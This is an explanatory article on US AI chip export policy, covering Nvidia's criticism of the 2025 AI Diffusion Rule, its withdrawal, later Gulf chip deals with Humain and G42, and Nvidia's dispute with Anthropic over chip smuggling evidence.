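# Nvidia's opposition to the AI Diffusion Rule and its support for Gulf chip deals

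## What was the AI Diffusion Rule, and why did Nvidia oppose it?

The AI Diffusion Rule was a US export regulation that would have limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy. The Biden administration issued it on 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, under the formal title "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion". Nvidia, the California company that designs most of the chips used for modern AI, condemned it the same day. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, two days before companies had to comply, so its caps were never enforced. Nvidia later used much the same arguments in disputes over chip sales to the Gulf, smuggling and a bill in Congress.

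The United States began restricting exports of AI chips to China in October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, had concluded that China's military and intelligence services would use the chips for weapons design, battlefield decisions and mass surveillance. Companies now needed a government permit, called an export licence, to ship advanced chips to China, and BIS denied applications by default. A year later BIS extended the licence requirement to more countries, including the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia.

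Nvidia had a lot of revenue at stake in any new export limits. It held over 80 per cent of the market for graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that does most AI work, according to Goldman (2025) in *Nvidia lashes out at Biden's last-minute export controls on AI chips*. According to TechInformed's *US tightens grip on chips with new export rules*, 56 per cent of its revenue came from outside the United States and 17 per cent from China. That leaves about 39 per cent from other foreign countries. The caps threatened less than that, because the rule exempted some of those countries, such as Taiwan and Japan. But Nvidia was also seeking business from governments that wanted to build national AI industries, and several of the richest were in the Gulf.

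### How the rule worked

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), exporting an advanced AI chip to any country would require a licence. Most of the chip provisions set out ways around that requirement. These were easier or harder to use depending on where the buyer was located and where its parent company was headquartered.

BIS decided which chips were advanced mainly by their total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip that went on sale in 2022, performs roughly 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The licence requirement started at a TPP of 4,800, or at 1,600 for chips that packed enough performance into a small area. BIS continued to use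 TPP after the rule ended, and set one of the thresholds in a January 2026 regulation on sales to China at 21,000, as Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026) explains.

Commentators sorted countries into three tiers. Tier 1 was 18 close allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Companies based there could keep buying chips without a licence once they certified that they would not pass them to outsiders. Tier 3 was China, Russia and the other countries under a US arms embargo, for which almost nothing changed. Tier 2 was everyone else, about 120 countries according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Biden administration proposes new rules on exporting AI chips* (2025), including Mexico, Israel, Portugal and Switzerland. Most Tier 2 countries had never needed a licence for these chips.

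A university or hospital in Tier 2 could buy up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence if it didn't use a distributor. The seller needed a licence for larger orders. BIS would lean towards approving these until the country reached its cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, and would refuse them after that. At 15,800 TPP per H100, the cap equals 50,000 H100s, which matches the White House fact sheet. A government could double its country's cap by bringing its export controls and technology security into line with Washington's.

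| Limit | TPP | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26,900,000 | about 1,700 |
| Tier 2 country cap, 2025–2027 | 790,000,000 | about 50,000 |
| The same cap with a government agreement | 1,580,000,000 | about 100,000 |
| Approved Tier 2 operator, per country, early 2025 | 633,000,000 | about 40,000 |
| Approved Tier 2 operator, per country, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | about 320,000 |

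BIS counted computing power rather than the number of chips because chips differ so much, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). As a side effect, a country's cap would cover fewer chips with each new generation, since a chip twice as powerful as the H100 would use up twice as much of it.

Data-centre operators could avoid the country caps by winning approval as "validated end users". A company based in Tier 1, such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, could apply once and then build almost anywhere outside Tier 3. It had to keep at least 75 per cent of its AI computing power in Tier 1 countries or the United States, and could put no more than 7 per cent in any other single country. American companies also had to keep half of their AI computing power in the United States. An operator based in Tier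 2 needed separate approval for each country, and its allowance grew each quarter on a schedule that BIS designed to lag the largest training clusters by about 12 months.

Approval came with heavy conditions, including twice-yearly chip counts, staff vetting, and proof that the operator no longer depended on advanced Chinese chips or networking equipment. These conditions appear in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a database entry that reproduces the operative text.

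The rule also created the first export controls on model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which are enough to run a copy of the model. The controls covered only closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, and only those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. No model at the time met that threshold, according to Sam Winter-Levy's 2025 analysis for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread*.

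The UAE and Saudi Arabia were also placed in Tier 2, but unlike Poland and Switzerland, they had needed licences since 2023. Winter-Levy describes how slowly those licences came. G42, the UAE's leading AI company, got access to Nvidia chips only after months of talks in which it agreed to sell its stakes in Chinese firms, remove its Huawei equipment and take Microsoft as a partner. The rule would therefore have loosened some restrictions on Gulf buyers. Small orders would no longer have needed a licence, and a company like G42 would have had a published route to several hundred thousand chips. But Gulf buyers would also have faced a fixed ceiling, and to exceed it they would have had to undergo American security inspections.

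### The administration's reasons

BIS worried mainly about diversion, in which legally exported chips are moved on to a buyer or country not allowed to have them. It cited "credible open-source reporting" that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries with no licence requirement. A Chinese company could also rent the chips remotely. Ed Mills, an analyst at Raymond James, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Chinese firms had used data centres in the Middle East and Southeast Asia to build AI models with technology they could not import. The administration responded by having approved operators, most of them American, control access to the chips.

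Officials also wanted the largest training clusters to stay in the United States and allied countries. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, compared the risk to the offshoring of battery and renewable-energy manufacturing. Officials were also tired of negotiating country by country, as they had over G42. They thought this approach had worked but could not scale, and that a standard set of caps and approvals would let them trade chips for security commitments with many countries at once. Winter-Levy thought much of this was conceptually sound, but warned that avoiding long licensing delays would take competent administration.

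### Nvidia's statement, claim by claim

Nvidia replied with a post on its company blog signed by Ned Finkle, its vice president of government affairs, who called the rule "misguided" and a "sweeping overreach". This was a new tone for Nvidia, which had usually left public policy fights to its trade associations. Goldman reports that the company spent just $90,000 on lobbying in Washington in 2022, rising to $500,000 in 2023. A month before the post, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had declined to criticise a new round of controls on chip-making equipment.

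He complained that officials had drafted it "in secret and without proper legislative review". The secrecy charge is weak. The White House said it had engaged with industry, members of Congress and foreign governments for ten months, and *Biden to further limit Nvidia AI chip exports in final push* (Hawkins and Leonard, 2025) reported the plan four days before its release. *Nvidia exec says the AI chipmaker 'looks forward' to Trump's return* (Dangor, 2025) cites a New York Times report that Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle had already lobbied against it. The rule also didn't need a vote in Congress, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025) cites, gave the executive branch authority over such controls.

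A better complaint is that BIS consulted too little on a measure that affected most of the world's countries. It issued the text as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency collects public comments. Groups with much milder views than Nvidia's made the same complaint.

Finkle called the rule a "200+ page regulatory morass." The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) published it in 41 pages of the Federal Register, the government's official journal, but those pages have three columns of small print, and a typescript of the same text would run far longer. Finkle had a point about the rule's complexity. Even Winter-Levy, who was broadly sympathetic, described the rule as complex, lengthy and full of carve-outs.

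Finkle wrote that the rule would control technology "already widely available in mainstream gaming PCs and consumer hardware". Taken literally, the licence requirement did cover a few gaming cards. PC Gamer's *Nvidia denounces Biden administration's 'rigged' and 'misguided' new AI chip export restrictions* named two, the RTX 4090 and the new RTX 5090, and expected everything below them to fall outside the rule. These are the most powerful cards Nvidia sells to gamers, so "mainstream" is an exaggeration.

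The exemptions matter more than the threshold here. BIS already had a licence exception, Advanced Computing Authorized, for powerful chips not designed or marketed for data centres. The Diffusion Rule widened it from a limited group of countries to "any destination worldwide", apart from arms-embargoed countries, Macau and companies based in them. A shop in Warsaw could therefore have kept importing RTX 4090s without a licence. The cards would not have counted towards Poland's cap, because BIS counted only the chips it licensed.

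An industry executive who spoke anonymously to The Philadelphia Inquirer insisted that the rule would limit access to gaming chips, whatever the government said. Tom's Hardware's *US AI Diffusion Policy may harm Nvidia's sales* raised the issue of distributors, who buy high-end graphics cards in bulk. The rule's small-order exception excludes sales through distributors, but gaming cards did not have to rely on it. Sellers would still have had to classify their products and make sure no Chinese company was behind the buyer, but Finkle's sentence suggests much more than that.

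He said the rules "would do nothing to enhance U.S. security", but in his statement he did not mention smuggling, remote access or foreign subsidiaries, the problems BIS said it was trying to solve. Those problems existed; Goldman notes that in July 2024 the Wall Street Journal described an underground network carrying Nvidia chips into China, with sellers in Singapore among the sources. Making large buyers in such places apply for a licence would have helped curb that trade.

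How much is harder to say, because nobody ever enforced the rule. The small-order exception was one obvious weakness, since it relied on each buyer's own certification. A smuggler with ten convincing shell companies could in principle have collected 17,000 H100s a year. Still, most Tier 2 countries had no licensing check at all before the rule, so even with gaps it would have been stricter than what it replaced.

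Finkle argued on economic grounds that the rule would "only weaken America's global competitiveness". Winter-Levy sets out the industry's fuller argument, that Tier 2 countries facing caps and paperwork would turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. Biden officials, who had spent much of the previous year on this concern, replied that China had no chips to spare. Huawei did not appear to have equipped any data centre outside China with its own advanced AI chips, and Chinese firms were still stockpiling and smuggling Western ones for use at home.

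That argument is the stronger one for early 2025, but it is weaker for the later years of the cap, which ran to the end of 2027. Winter-Levy acknowledged that American leverage might erode as Chinese production grew. He also saw a diplomatic problem unrelated to Huawei, because the rule put India and many NATO members in the second tier.

Finkle also accused the administration of trying to "rig market outcomes". In a sense it was, because the rule openly favoured operators from the United States and its closest allies, and steered the biggest data centres towards America. Officials regarded that as the purpose of the policy. The rule meant Nvidia's sales would shift from the governments and local firms it had been cultivating to a handful of giant cloud companies.

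Finkle opened and closed the statement by praising Donald Trump's first term, writing that the government had then laid the foundation for American success in AI and let industry "win on merit". This account is selective, since Mills said the tightening of technology trade with China "really started under Trump". Finkle was writing a week before the inauguration about a rule that the next president could drop, so the praise is easier to understand as lobbying.

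### Who else objected

Oracle, a cloud computing company that was expanding abroad, criticized the rule more angrily than Nvidia did. Winter-Levy quotes it calling the rule "by far history's worst government technology idea". He thought some of the two companies' opposition was self-serving, since the rule would restrict their sales and disrupt their building plans, but he took the argument about Chinese competitors seriously.

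Trade bodies objected to the rule's substance, to how it was made, or to both. John Neuffer of the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, said the rule would cede "strategic markets to our competitors" and, in remarks carried by Space Daily, objected that it came "without any meaningful input from industry". The Information Technology Industry Council warned that haste could fragment supply chains, and its president asked Congress to overturn the rule if Trump did not. Unlike Finkle, who claimed the rule had no security value, the National Foreign Trade Council (NFTC) objected only to the procedure. It said its members supported the security aim, but that BIS seemed to have worked outside the standard process for making rules.

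Microsoft had reportedly lobbied against the rule too, but once the text was out its president, Brad Smith, said the company was confident it could "comply fully". Microsoft was the kind of operator that stood to win blanket approval. Outright supporters of the rule included the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic.

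The rule took legal effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters did not have to follow the new licence requirements until 15 May, the day the 120-day comment period was due to close. BIS put up a public dashboard to count each country's chips against its allocation. Gina Raimondo, the outgoing commerce secretary, said she hoped her successors would use the 120 days to listen to industry and partner countries, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported.

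## What did Nvidia gain in the Gulf after the rule was withdrawn?

Nvidia gained a chance to sell far more chips in the Gulf than the AI Diffusion Rule's country caps would have allowed, but it still needed the US government's permission to ship them. A licence requirement for sales to Saudi and Emirati buyers, dating from 2023, remained in place. Permission came through deals between governments, and more slowly than the announcements. On the same day in November 2025, the Saudi company Humain said it would buy 600,000 Nvidia chips and US officials authorised it to buy at most 35,000.

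### The withdrawal

Axios published *Trump to scrap Biden's "AI diffusion rule" Thursday in win for chipmakers* the week before Trump visited Saudi Arabia and the UAE, whose governments were both lobbying hard for looser limits. Nvidia's shares closed more than 3 per cent higher on the news, and a BIS spokesperson promised "a much simpler rule" to replace Biden's.

The formal announcement, BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), followed on 13 May. BIS said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies with paperwork and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffery Kessler, the head of BIS, told enforcement staff not to enforce the rule. BIS also promised one regulation to repeal it formally and another to replace it.

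Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* explains three guidance documents that BIS issued the same day. The first warned that using advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend line, risked breaking US law, even outside the United States. The second said exporters might need a licence if they knew their chips would train AI models for Chinese companies, because such models could serve military intelligence or weapons programmes. The third listed warning signs of diversion, such as a customer who had never bought advanced chips before October 2022.

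The formal repeal took 18 months. In the meantime, the rule's worldwide licence requirement stayed in the regulations, and BIS chose where to enforce it. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (Wise, 2026) reports that this left exporters unsure whether BIS had also stopped enforcing an older requirement, which covered Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. BIS told them on 31 May 2026 that it was still enforcing the older requirement.

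BIS finally repealed most of the rule on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The regulation that repealed it is also the closest thing to the promised replacement. It has no tiers or national caps, but it requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is a qualifying American company. It also limits how much computing power data centres abroad can rent to Chinese firms. All five countries had been in Tier 2, so Nvidia's freedom to sell there without licences lasted about a year and a half.

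### What Huang praised and what he attacked

On Nvidia's earnings call of 28 May 2025, Huang called the withdrawal "really terrific" and credited Trump by name (Sternlicht, 2025, *Nvidia’s CEO blasted Trump policy that will cost the company $10.5 billion*). He also said he was honoured to have joined the president for the announcement of AI projects in the UAE.

His best-known remark from that month, that export controls had been "a failure", was about the restrictions on sales to China. He made it in Taipei a week before the call. The Trump administration had just tightened those restrictions by stopping sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for Chinese customers. Nvidia told investors that this would cost it $10.5 billion in revenue in the first half of the year. The Diffusion Rule changed almost nothing for China, so its withdrawal did not restore any of that revenue.

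The first Gulf order fell far short of making up the difference. At an assumed price of $50,000 a chip, its 18,000 chips would bring in $900 million, while 600,000 chips would bring in $30 billion. That larger sum helps explain why Nvidia spent so much effort on the region.

### Saudi Arabia

Nvidia and Humain, owned by the Saudi state investment fund, announced the first order on 13 May 2025, the day BIS dropped the rule. Humain would start with 18,000 GB300s, among Nvidia's most powerful chips, and planned to install several hundred thousand Nvidia chips over five years.

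Converting the order into total processing performance (TPP) shows how it would have fared under the Diffusion Rule. Nvidia's specifications put a GB300 at about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second. Multiplying 15,000 by 4 gives a TPP of 60,000. (At 16 bits the result is about 40,000, but BIS uses the highest figure.) The whole order therefore comes to:

18,000 × 60,000 = 1,080,000,000 TPP

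The rule capped each Tier 2 country at 790 million TPP in total for 2025 to 2027. The first 13,000 or so chips of Humain's order would have used up Saudi Arabia's allowance for all three years, and the remaining 5,000 would have exceeded it. A government agreement with Washington would have doubled the cap, which was enough to cover the full order.

Humain could also have applied to become an approved operator. An approved operator's limit would have started at 633 million TPP, too little for this order, and risen to 5,064 million in 2027, enough for about 84,000 GB300s. Approval would have required Humain to accept inspections and restrictions on Chinese equipment. So the Diffusion Rule would have delayed the first order and attached conditions to it, but would not necessarily have blocked it.

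The US authorised the exports six months after the order. Hancock (2026), in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk*, writes that Trump hosted the Saudi crown prince, Huang and Elon Musk at an investment forum in Washington on 19 November 2025. That day Humain announced its plan for 600,000 chips, and Musk announced a 500-megawatt data centre with Humain that would run on Nvidia chips. Hours later the Commerce Department authorised exports of up to 35,000 GB300s "to both G42 and Humain".

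That phrase could mean 35,000 chips for each company or 35,000 between them. If it means 35,000 each, Humain's share is 2.1 billion TPP, which is well over the Diffusion Rule's standard country cap but less than half of what an approved operator could have had by 2027. The plan for 600,000 chips went far beyond what the rule would have allowed a single Saudi company.

Humain's next announcement, in October 2026, was for a much smaller installation of around 27,000 Nvidia GPUs, with up to 84 megawatts of computing capacity. The first phase was due to start in the last quarter of 2026 and the large deployments in mid-2027. According to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026), 50 of the 84 megawatts were for an unnamed American customer.

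### The United Arab Emirates

The Emirati plans were larger. During Trump's visit in May 2025, the UAE announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which would be the biggest outside the United States. The main project there is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt computing cluster that G42 is developing with several American companies. Nvidia is to supply it with GB300s. If Stargate UAE used as much power per chip as Humain's October plan calls for, it would hold about 320,000 GPUs.

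The biggest legal change came on 10 July 2026, when BIS moved the UAE into a group of countries that get favourable treatment under US export rules (*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, Federal Register, 2026). BIS kept the licence requirement for advanced AI chips going to the UAE but exempted Emirati government agencies, G42 and its subsidiary Core42, and eight American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. It set no limit on how many chips these approved buyers could buy.

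Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* notes that press coverage made the change sound broader than it was. Other Emirati companies, including state-owned ones, still need a licence. Approved buyers also need one if the chips would go to a prohibited user or purpose.

BIS also set G42 and Core42's approval to expire on 6 April 2027. If they have not become American companies by then, they will have to apply to keep it. The eight American companies' approvals have no expiry date. Washington was still favouring its own companies, a practice Finkle had attacked in January 2025 as an attempt to "rig market outcomes". It also consulted the public less. The Diffusion Rule had come with a 120-day comment period, whereas the UAE regulation took effect the day BIS released it.

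The main deals were at different stages:

| Date | Buyer | Amount | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Humain | 18,000 GB300s | Announced |
| May 2025 | G42 and partners | 1-gigawatt Stargate UAE, within a 5-gigawatt campus | Announced |
| November 2025 | Humain | 600,000 Nvidia chips | Announced |
| November 2025 | G42 and Humain | Up to 35,000 GB300s, each or combined | Authorised |
| July 2026 | Approved buyers in the UAE | No stated limit | Authorised without individual licences |
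| October 2026 | Humain | About 27,000 GPUs, up to 84 megawatts | Announced, with work due to start in late 2026 |

Deliveries are harder to confirm, because chips can be announced or authorised without having arrived. One of the few firm figures came from Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who said in November 2025 that the company already had computing power in the UAE equal to 21,500 A100s, an older Nvidia chip. Microsoft had shipped those chips under licences from the Biden administration, so they were not a result of the rule's withdrawal.

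### How the deals differ from tiers

Under the Diffusion Rule, a company in Riyadh or Lisbon could have looked up its country's cap and the conditions for exceeding it. In a bilateral deal, the US and the other government negotiate who may buy chips and what the US gets in return.

The White House said in May 2025 that the UAE would bring its national security regulations closer to America's, with protections against diversion. The UAE also promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those at home. In the July 2026 regulation, BIS cited Emirati investment in the United States, which it valued at over $1 trillion, and the UAE's help in a recent American military operation against Iran. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) also linked the change to the UAE's growing part in American strategy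 towards Iran.

Other companies in the UAE can apply to join the list. The commerce secretary has 30 days to decide, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. BIS says it will weigh each applicant's compliance record along with American security and foreign policy interests. It has not published a formula that companies could use to predict whether they will succeed.

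Negotiating this way lets officials ask for things they could not require in a general rule, such as G42 becoming an American company. It is also slow, which is why the Biden administration wanted to stop. The slowness mattered less to Nvidia in the Gulf, where a handful of state-backed buyers wanted hundreds of thousands of chips. A few successful negotiations there could be worth more to the company than permission to sell a modest number of chips in each of a hundred countries.

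### Should the Gulf build on American chips?

Huang argued for these sales by saying that America should "get the American stack out to the world". The stack is everything an AI system runs on, from the chips to the software that programmers use to control them. Programmers who learn Nvidia's software and write their code for it have trouble switching. On this view, a country that starts with Nvidia will probably stay with it, and one that starts with Huawei will give a Chinese competitor money and experienced users.

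The argument makes sense, but in 2025 Huawei had few advanced chips to export, and BIS's guidance had just made them legally risky to use anywhere. Selling chips also secures only part of the AI stack. The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026) points out that Gulf countries can adopt cheap Chinese AI models whose developers publish the weights. Nvidia chips can run those models too.

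Critics of the sales worried most about diversion. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* notes that the administration negotiated the 2025 deals while licence requirements meant to prevent diversion were still in force. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, replied to critics that the newest systems came in racks weighing about two tons, which an inspector could simply count. BIS also has an export control officer in the UAE. These are good answers to the fear that someone will move a large shipment of chips out of a known data centre.

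They do not cover remote access, through which a Chinese company can rent chips that never leave Abu Dhabi. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export. The May 2025 guidance covered some AI training for Chinese companies, but only where it might serve military intelligence or weapons programmes.

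The November 2026 regulation goes further by requiring exporters to get a licence if they know a data centre will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP, the equivalent of 200 GB300s. The Washington Institute's *The Gulf Is America's Next AI Security Test* judged that significant loopholes remained in the Gulf.

In January 2024, before any of these deals, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party asked the Commerce Department to consider restricting G42 over its links to Huawei and other Chinese firms. Supporters of the deals can fairly cite G42's break with its Chinese partners as proof that access to American chips wins real concessions. But G42 is only one company, and according to The Week, Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent have spent nearly a decade building data centres and telecoms networks across the Gulf, and much of that equipment is still running.

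Another objection was that the deals would move computing power abroad, whereas the Diffusion Rule was meant to keep the largest clusters in the United States and allied countries. The UAE's promise to match its data centres with American ones partly addresses this. American companies will also use much of the Gulf capacity, as Humain's October plan shows. But the data centres would still be in the Gulf, so in a serious dispute the host government would control the site and its electricity, although Washington could cut off new chips and support.

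### How secure the deals looked in November 2026

Huang, Nvidia's main salesman to Gulf governments, resigned on 12 November 2026. Nvidia made its finance chief, Colette Kress, interim chief executive and said it expected to meet its commitments to customers without interruption. Al-Monitor's *What does Nvidia CEO’s resignation mean for the Middle East’s AI buildout?* (2026) linked his departure to an espionage scandal and warned that the effects could reach the region's technology sector.

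Two analysts who spoke to Hancock expected the existing deals to survive. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute said the deals were based on agreements between governments but would lose some momentum without Huang. Winter-Levy assumed that Nvidia would honour its contracts, check more carefully how customers used its chips and make "fewer splashy announcements of new deals".

Gulf governments worried more about Washington, where the scandal had strengthened calls in Congress for tighter chip controls. Nvidia's willingness to sell would not help if US officials became slower to approve exports. Even so, Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026) reported that Israel, the UAE and Qatar were working more closely with the Trump administration on technology. In *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity*, Essaid (2026) even thought that uncertainty over American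 policy might give Gulf companies an edge.

The UAE's position looked stronger than Saudi Arabia's. A regulation gave the UAE's approved buyers licence-free access, while Humain still depended on licences that officials could delay or refuse. But G42's approval had less than five months left.

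## Was Nvidia right to dismiss Anthropic's claims about chip smuggling?

Nvidia was right about the two examples it mocked but wrong about smuggling in general. Anthropic had written about processors hidden in a fake pregnancy belly and graphics cards packed with live lobsters. Both incidents happened, but neither involved a chip that anyone would use to train modern AI. Anthropic also claimed more broadly that smugglers were moving restricted chips to China through shell companies. It had reasonable evidence for this in April 2025, and there is much more now. In December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive told the Senate that he believed smuggling was happening.

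### Why Anthropic backed the rule

Anthropic sent its comments on the AI Diffusion Rule to the Commerce Department on 29 April 2025 and published a summary the next day. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) "strongly supports" the rule and asks the Trump administration to keep and strengthen it.

Anthropic's case rested on the view that AI systems become more capable as developers train them with more computing power. It expected extremely powerful AI as soon as late 2026 or 2027, so it thought the next few years of chip supply mattered most. It cited estimates by the research group Epoch AI that American labs had been increasing their training compute fivefold a year since late 2021, and Chinese labs threefold. If those rates held for three years, the gap would widen by a factor of (5/3)<sup>3</sup>, or about 4.6. Anthropic also calculated that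 Huawei's newest chip did half as much computing per watt as Nvidia's GB200.

Anthropic was less careful in using DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, as evidence. Its summary, *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), attributed DeepSeek's need for two to four times as much power as American companies to chip restrictions. But the longer submission quotes DeepSeek's founder, who was talking about computing power and said part of the gap was due to less efficient use of data. DeepSeek's success showed how much advanced Nvidia chips were worth to a Chinese lab, but the company had bought its first 10,000 legally, before the controls existed.

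Anthropic proposed three changes to the rule:

1. Tier 2 countries that protect their data centres well should be able to buy more chips if they sign agreements with Washington to stop smuggling and match its technology controls.
2. Buyers in Tier 2 should need a licence for smaller orders. Anthropic valued the rule's licence-free allowance of 1,700 H100s at about $40 million, and feared that smugglers would split their purchases to stay under it.
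3. Congress should give BIS more money for enforcement.

The first proposal would have helped countries like the UAE. Anthropic had already suggested such bilateral agreements in March 2025, as a condition for hosting data centres with more than 50,000 American chips, and noted that the Diffusion Rule allowed for them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *AI Firm Calls on Trump to Tighten Chip Controls* (2025). The Trump administration later negotiated with Gulf governments one at a time, but Anthropic could not have opposed that policy simply because it relied on bilateral deals. Anthropic would have kept the caps for countries that did not reach a deal.

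Anthropic described China's smuggling operations as "sophisticated" and said the chips in known cases were worth hundreds of millions of dollars. It cited chips hidden in fake pregnancy bellies and chips packed with live lobsters as examples of "creative methods to circumvent export controls". It also said Chinese firms were rapidly setting up shell companies in third countries.

### Nvidia's reply

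Nvidia responded only to the colourful part of Anthropic's claims. A spokesperson said American firms should innovate rather than "tell tall tales" about smuggling "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" in baby bumps or with lobsters (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling 'tall tales'*). The spokesperson also said that China had half of the world's AI researchers and that America could not "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI".

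Anthropic stood by its submission. Its spokesperson said that "national security is bigger than the interest of any single company" and called the problem of shell companies and smuggling "well-documented". Nvidia's statement had not mentioned shell companies.

Both companies had money at stake. Nvidia wanted to sell chips to countries whose purchases the rule would have capped. TechSpot suggested that Anthropic, which buys computing power, wanted to keep Nvidia's hardware in the United States to secure its own supply and limit competition. Caps on foreign buyers could have left more chips for American buyers, and tighter controls on China would have held back rivals such as DeepSeek. Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors, was also among the cloud companies best placed to win blanket approval under the rule. These interests are a reason to check both companies' claims against other evidence,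 though they don't show whether smuggling was happening.

In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which it had earlier accused of telling tall tales about chip smuggling. Anthropic planned to use up to a gigawatt of computing capacity built on Nvidia systems. Nvidia therefore stood to profit from Anthropic's success.

The argument continued after the investment. According to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), Trump said in December 2025 that he would let Nvidia sell the H200, a more powerful relative of the H100, to approved customers in China. The following month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared selling such chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. He was attacking the business of an investor that had just promised Anthropic billions, though stricter controls would still have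 hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

### The pregnancy belly and the lobsters

Chinese customs officers stopped a woman crossing from Macau to Zhuhai on 25 November 2022. She said she was five or six months pregnant but looked much further along. The officers found 202 processors and nine smartphones under a prosthetic belly, according to BQ Prime's *Woman With Fake Baby Bump Caught Smuggling Computer Chips Into China*. The National's *How lobsters and prosthetic baby bumps entered the AI chip export debate* (2025) links Anthropic's wording to a technology website's story from that year.

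Tom's Hardware's *Smuggler Hid Over 200 Alder Lake CPUs in Fake Silicone Belly* reported that the processors came from Intel's Alder Lake range. These are ordinary PC processors, which US export controls on AI chips did not cover. *Smuggler over 200 Intel CPUs into China with fake pregnant belly* treated the case as an attempt to avoid tax, which is a more likely motive than evading export controls.

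Five months later, on 28 April 2023, customs officers at the bridge linking Hong Kong to Zhuhai and Macau searched a private car whose occupants had declared it empty. They found about 280 kilograms of live lobsters and 70 "high-value computer display cards" in the boot and arrested two men, according to Hong Kong Customs (2023). Officers valued the goods at about HK$600,000, or roughly US$77,000.

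PC Gamer's *Two men are facing jail time after trying to smuggle GPUs* identified the cards as Nvidia Quadro K2200s, a 2014 model selling for $160 each. Nobody needed these cards for AI. A K2200 performs about 1.4 trillion 32-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 45, far below the 4,800 at which the licence requirement began.

So Anthropic was wrong to present these cases as attempts to get around export controls, but Nvidia was also wrong to call them tall tales, since customs officers had recorded both. TechSpot found Nvidia's reaction confusing for that reason, though it acknowledged that Nvidia might say the belly had held no Nvidia chips.

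The lobster case also weakens Nvidia's point about size. Nvidia sold one version of the H100 as a plug-in card not much larger than a high-end gaming card, and 70 of those would also fit in a car boot. At about $23,500 each, the price implied by Anthropic's figures, they would be worth around $1.6 million. This does not prove that anyone moved H100s this way, but it does mean that only some AI hardware is "large" and "heavy".

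### "No evidence of any AI chip diversion"

Huang went further than his spokesperson on 17 May 2025, four days after the administration dropped the Diffusion Rule. He said in Taipei, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion" (Droulers, 2025, *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China*). He said a Grace Blackwell system, which can hold 72 GPUs, weighs nearly two tons, "so you're not going to be putting that in your pocket". He also said Nvidia's customers knew the rules and monitored themselves carefully because they wanted to keep buying.

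The weight argument applies only to Nvidia's newest and largest products. Smugglers can move even these without physically hiding them, because two tons is an ordinary load for a lorry, and a shell company can order servers openly, receive them as freight and send them on with false paperwork.

There was also evidence of smuggling when Huang made his denial. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud involving about $390 million worth of servers that officials thought might contain Nvidia chips. These were only charges, but they fit Anthropic's description of cases worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Droulers mentions the Singapore investigation in the same article as Huang's denial.

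Stronger evidence came from a criminal case in Texas. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. Prosecutors said that Hsu and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025, a period that overlapped with Nvidia and Anthropic's dispute over smuggling. Because the defendants had admitted guilt and not just been charged, nobody could reasonably say by late 2025 that there was no evidence of smuggling.

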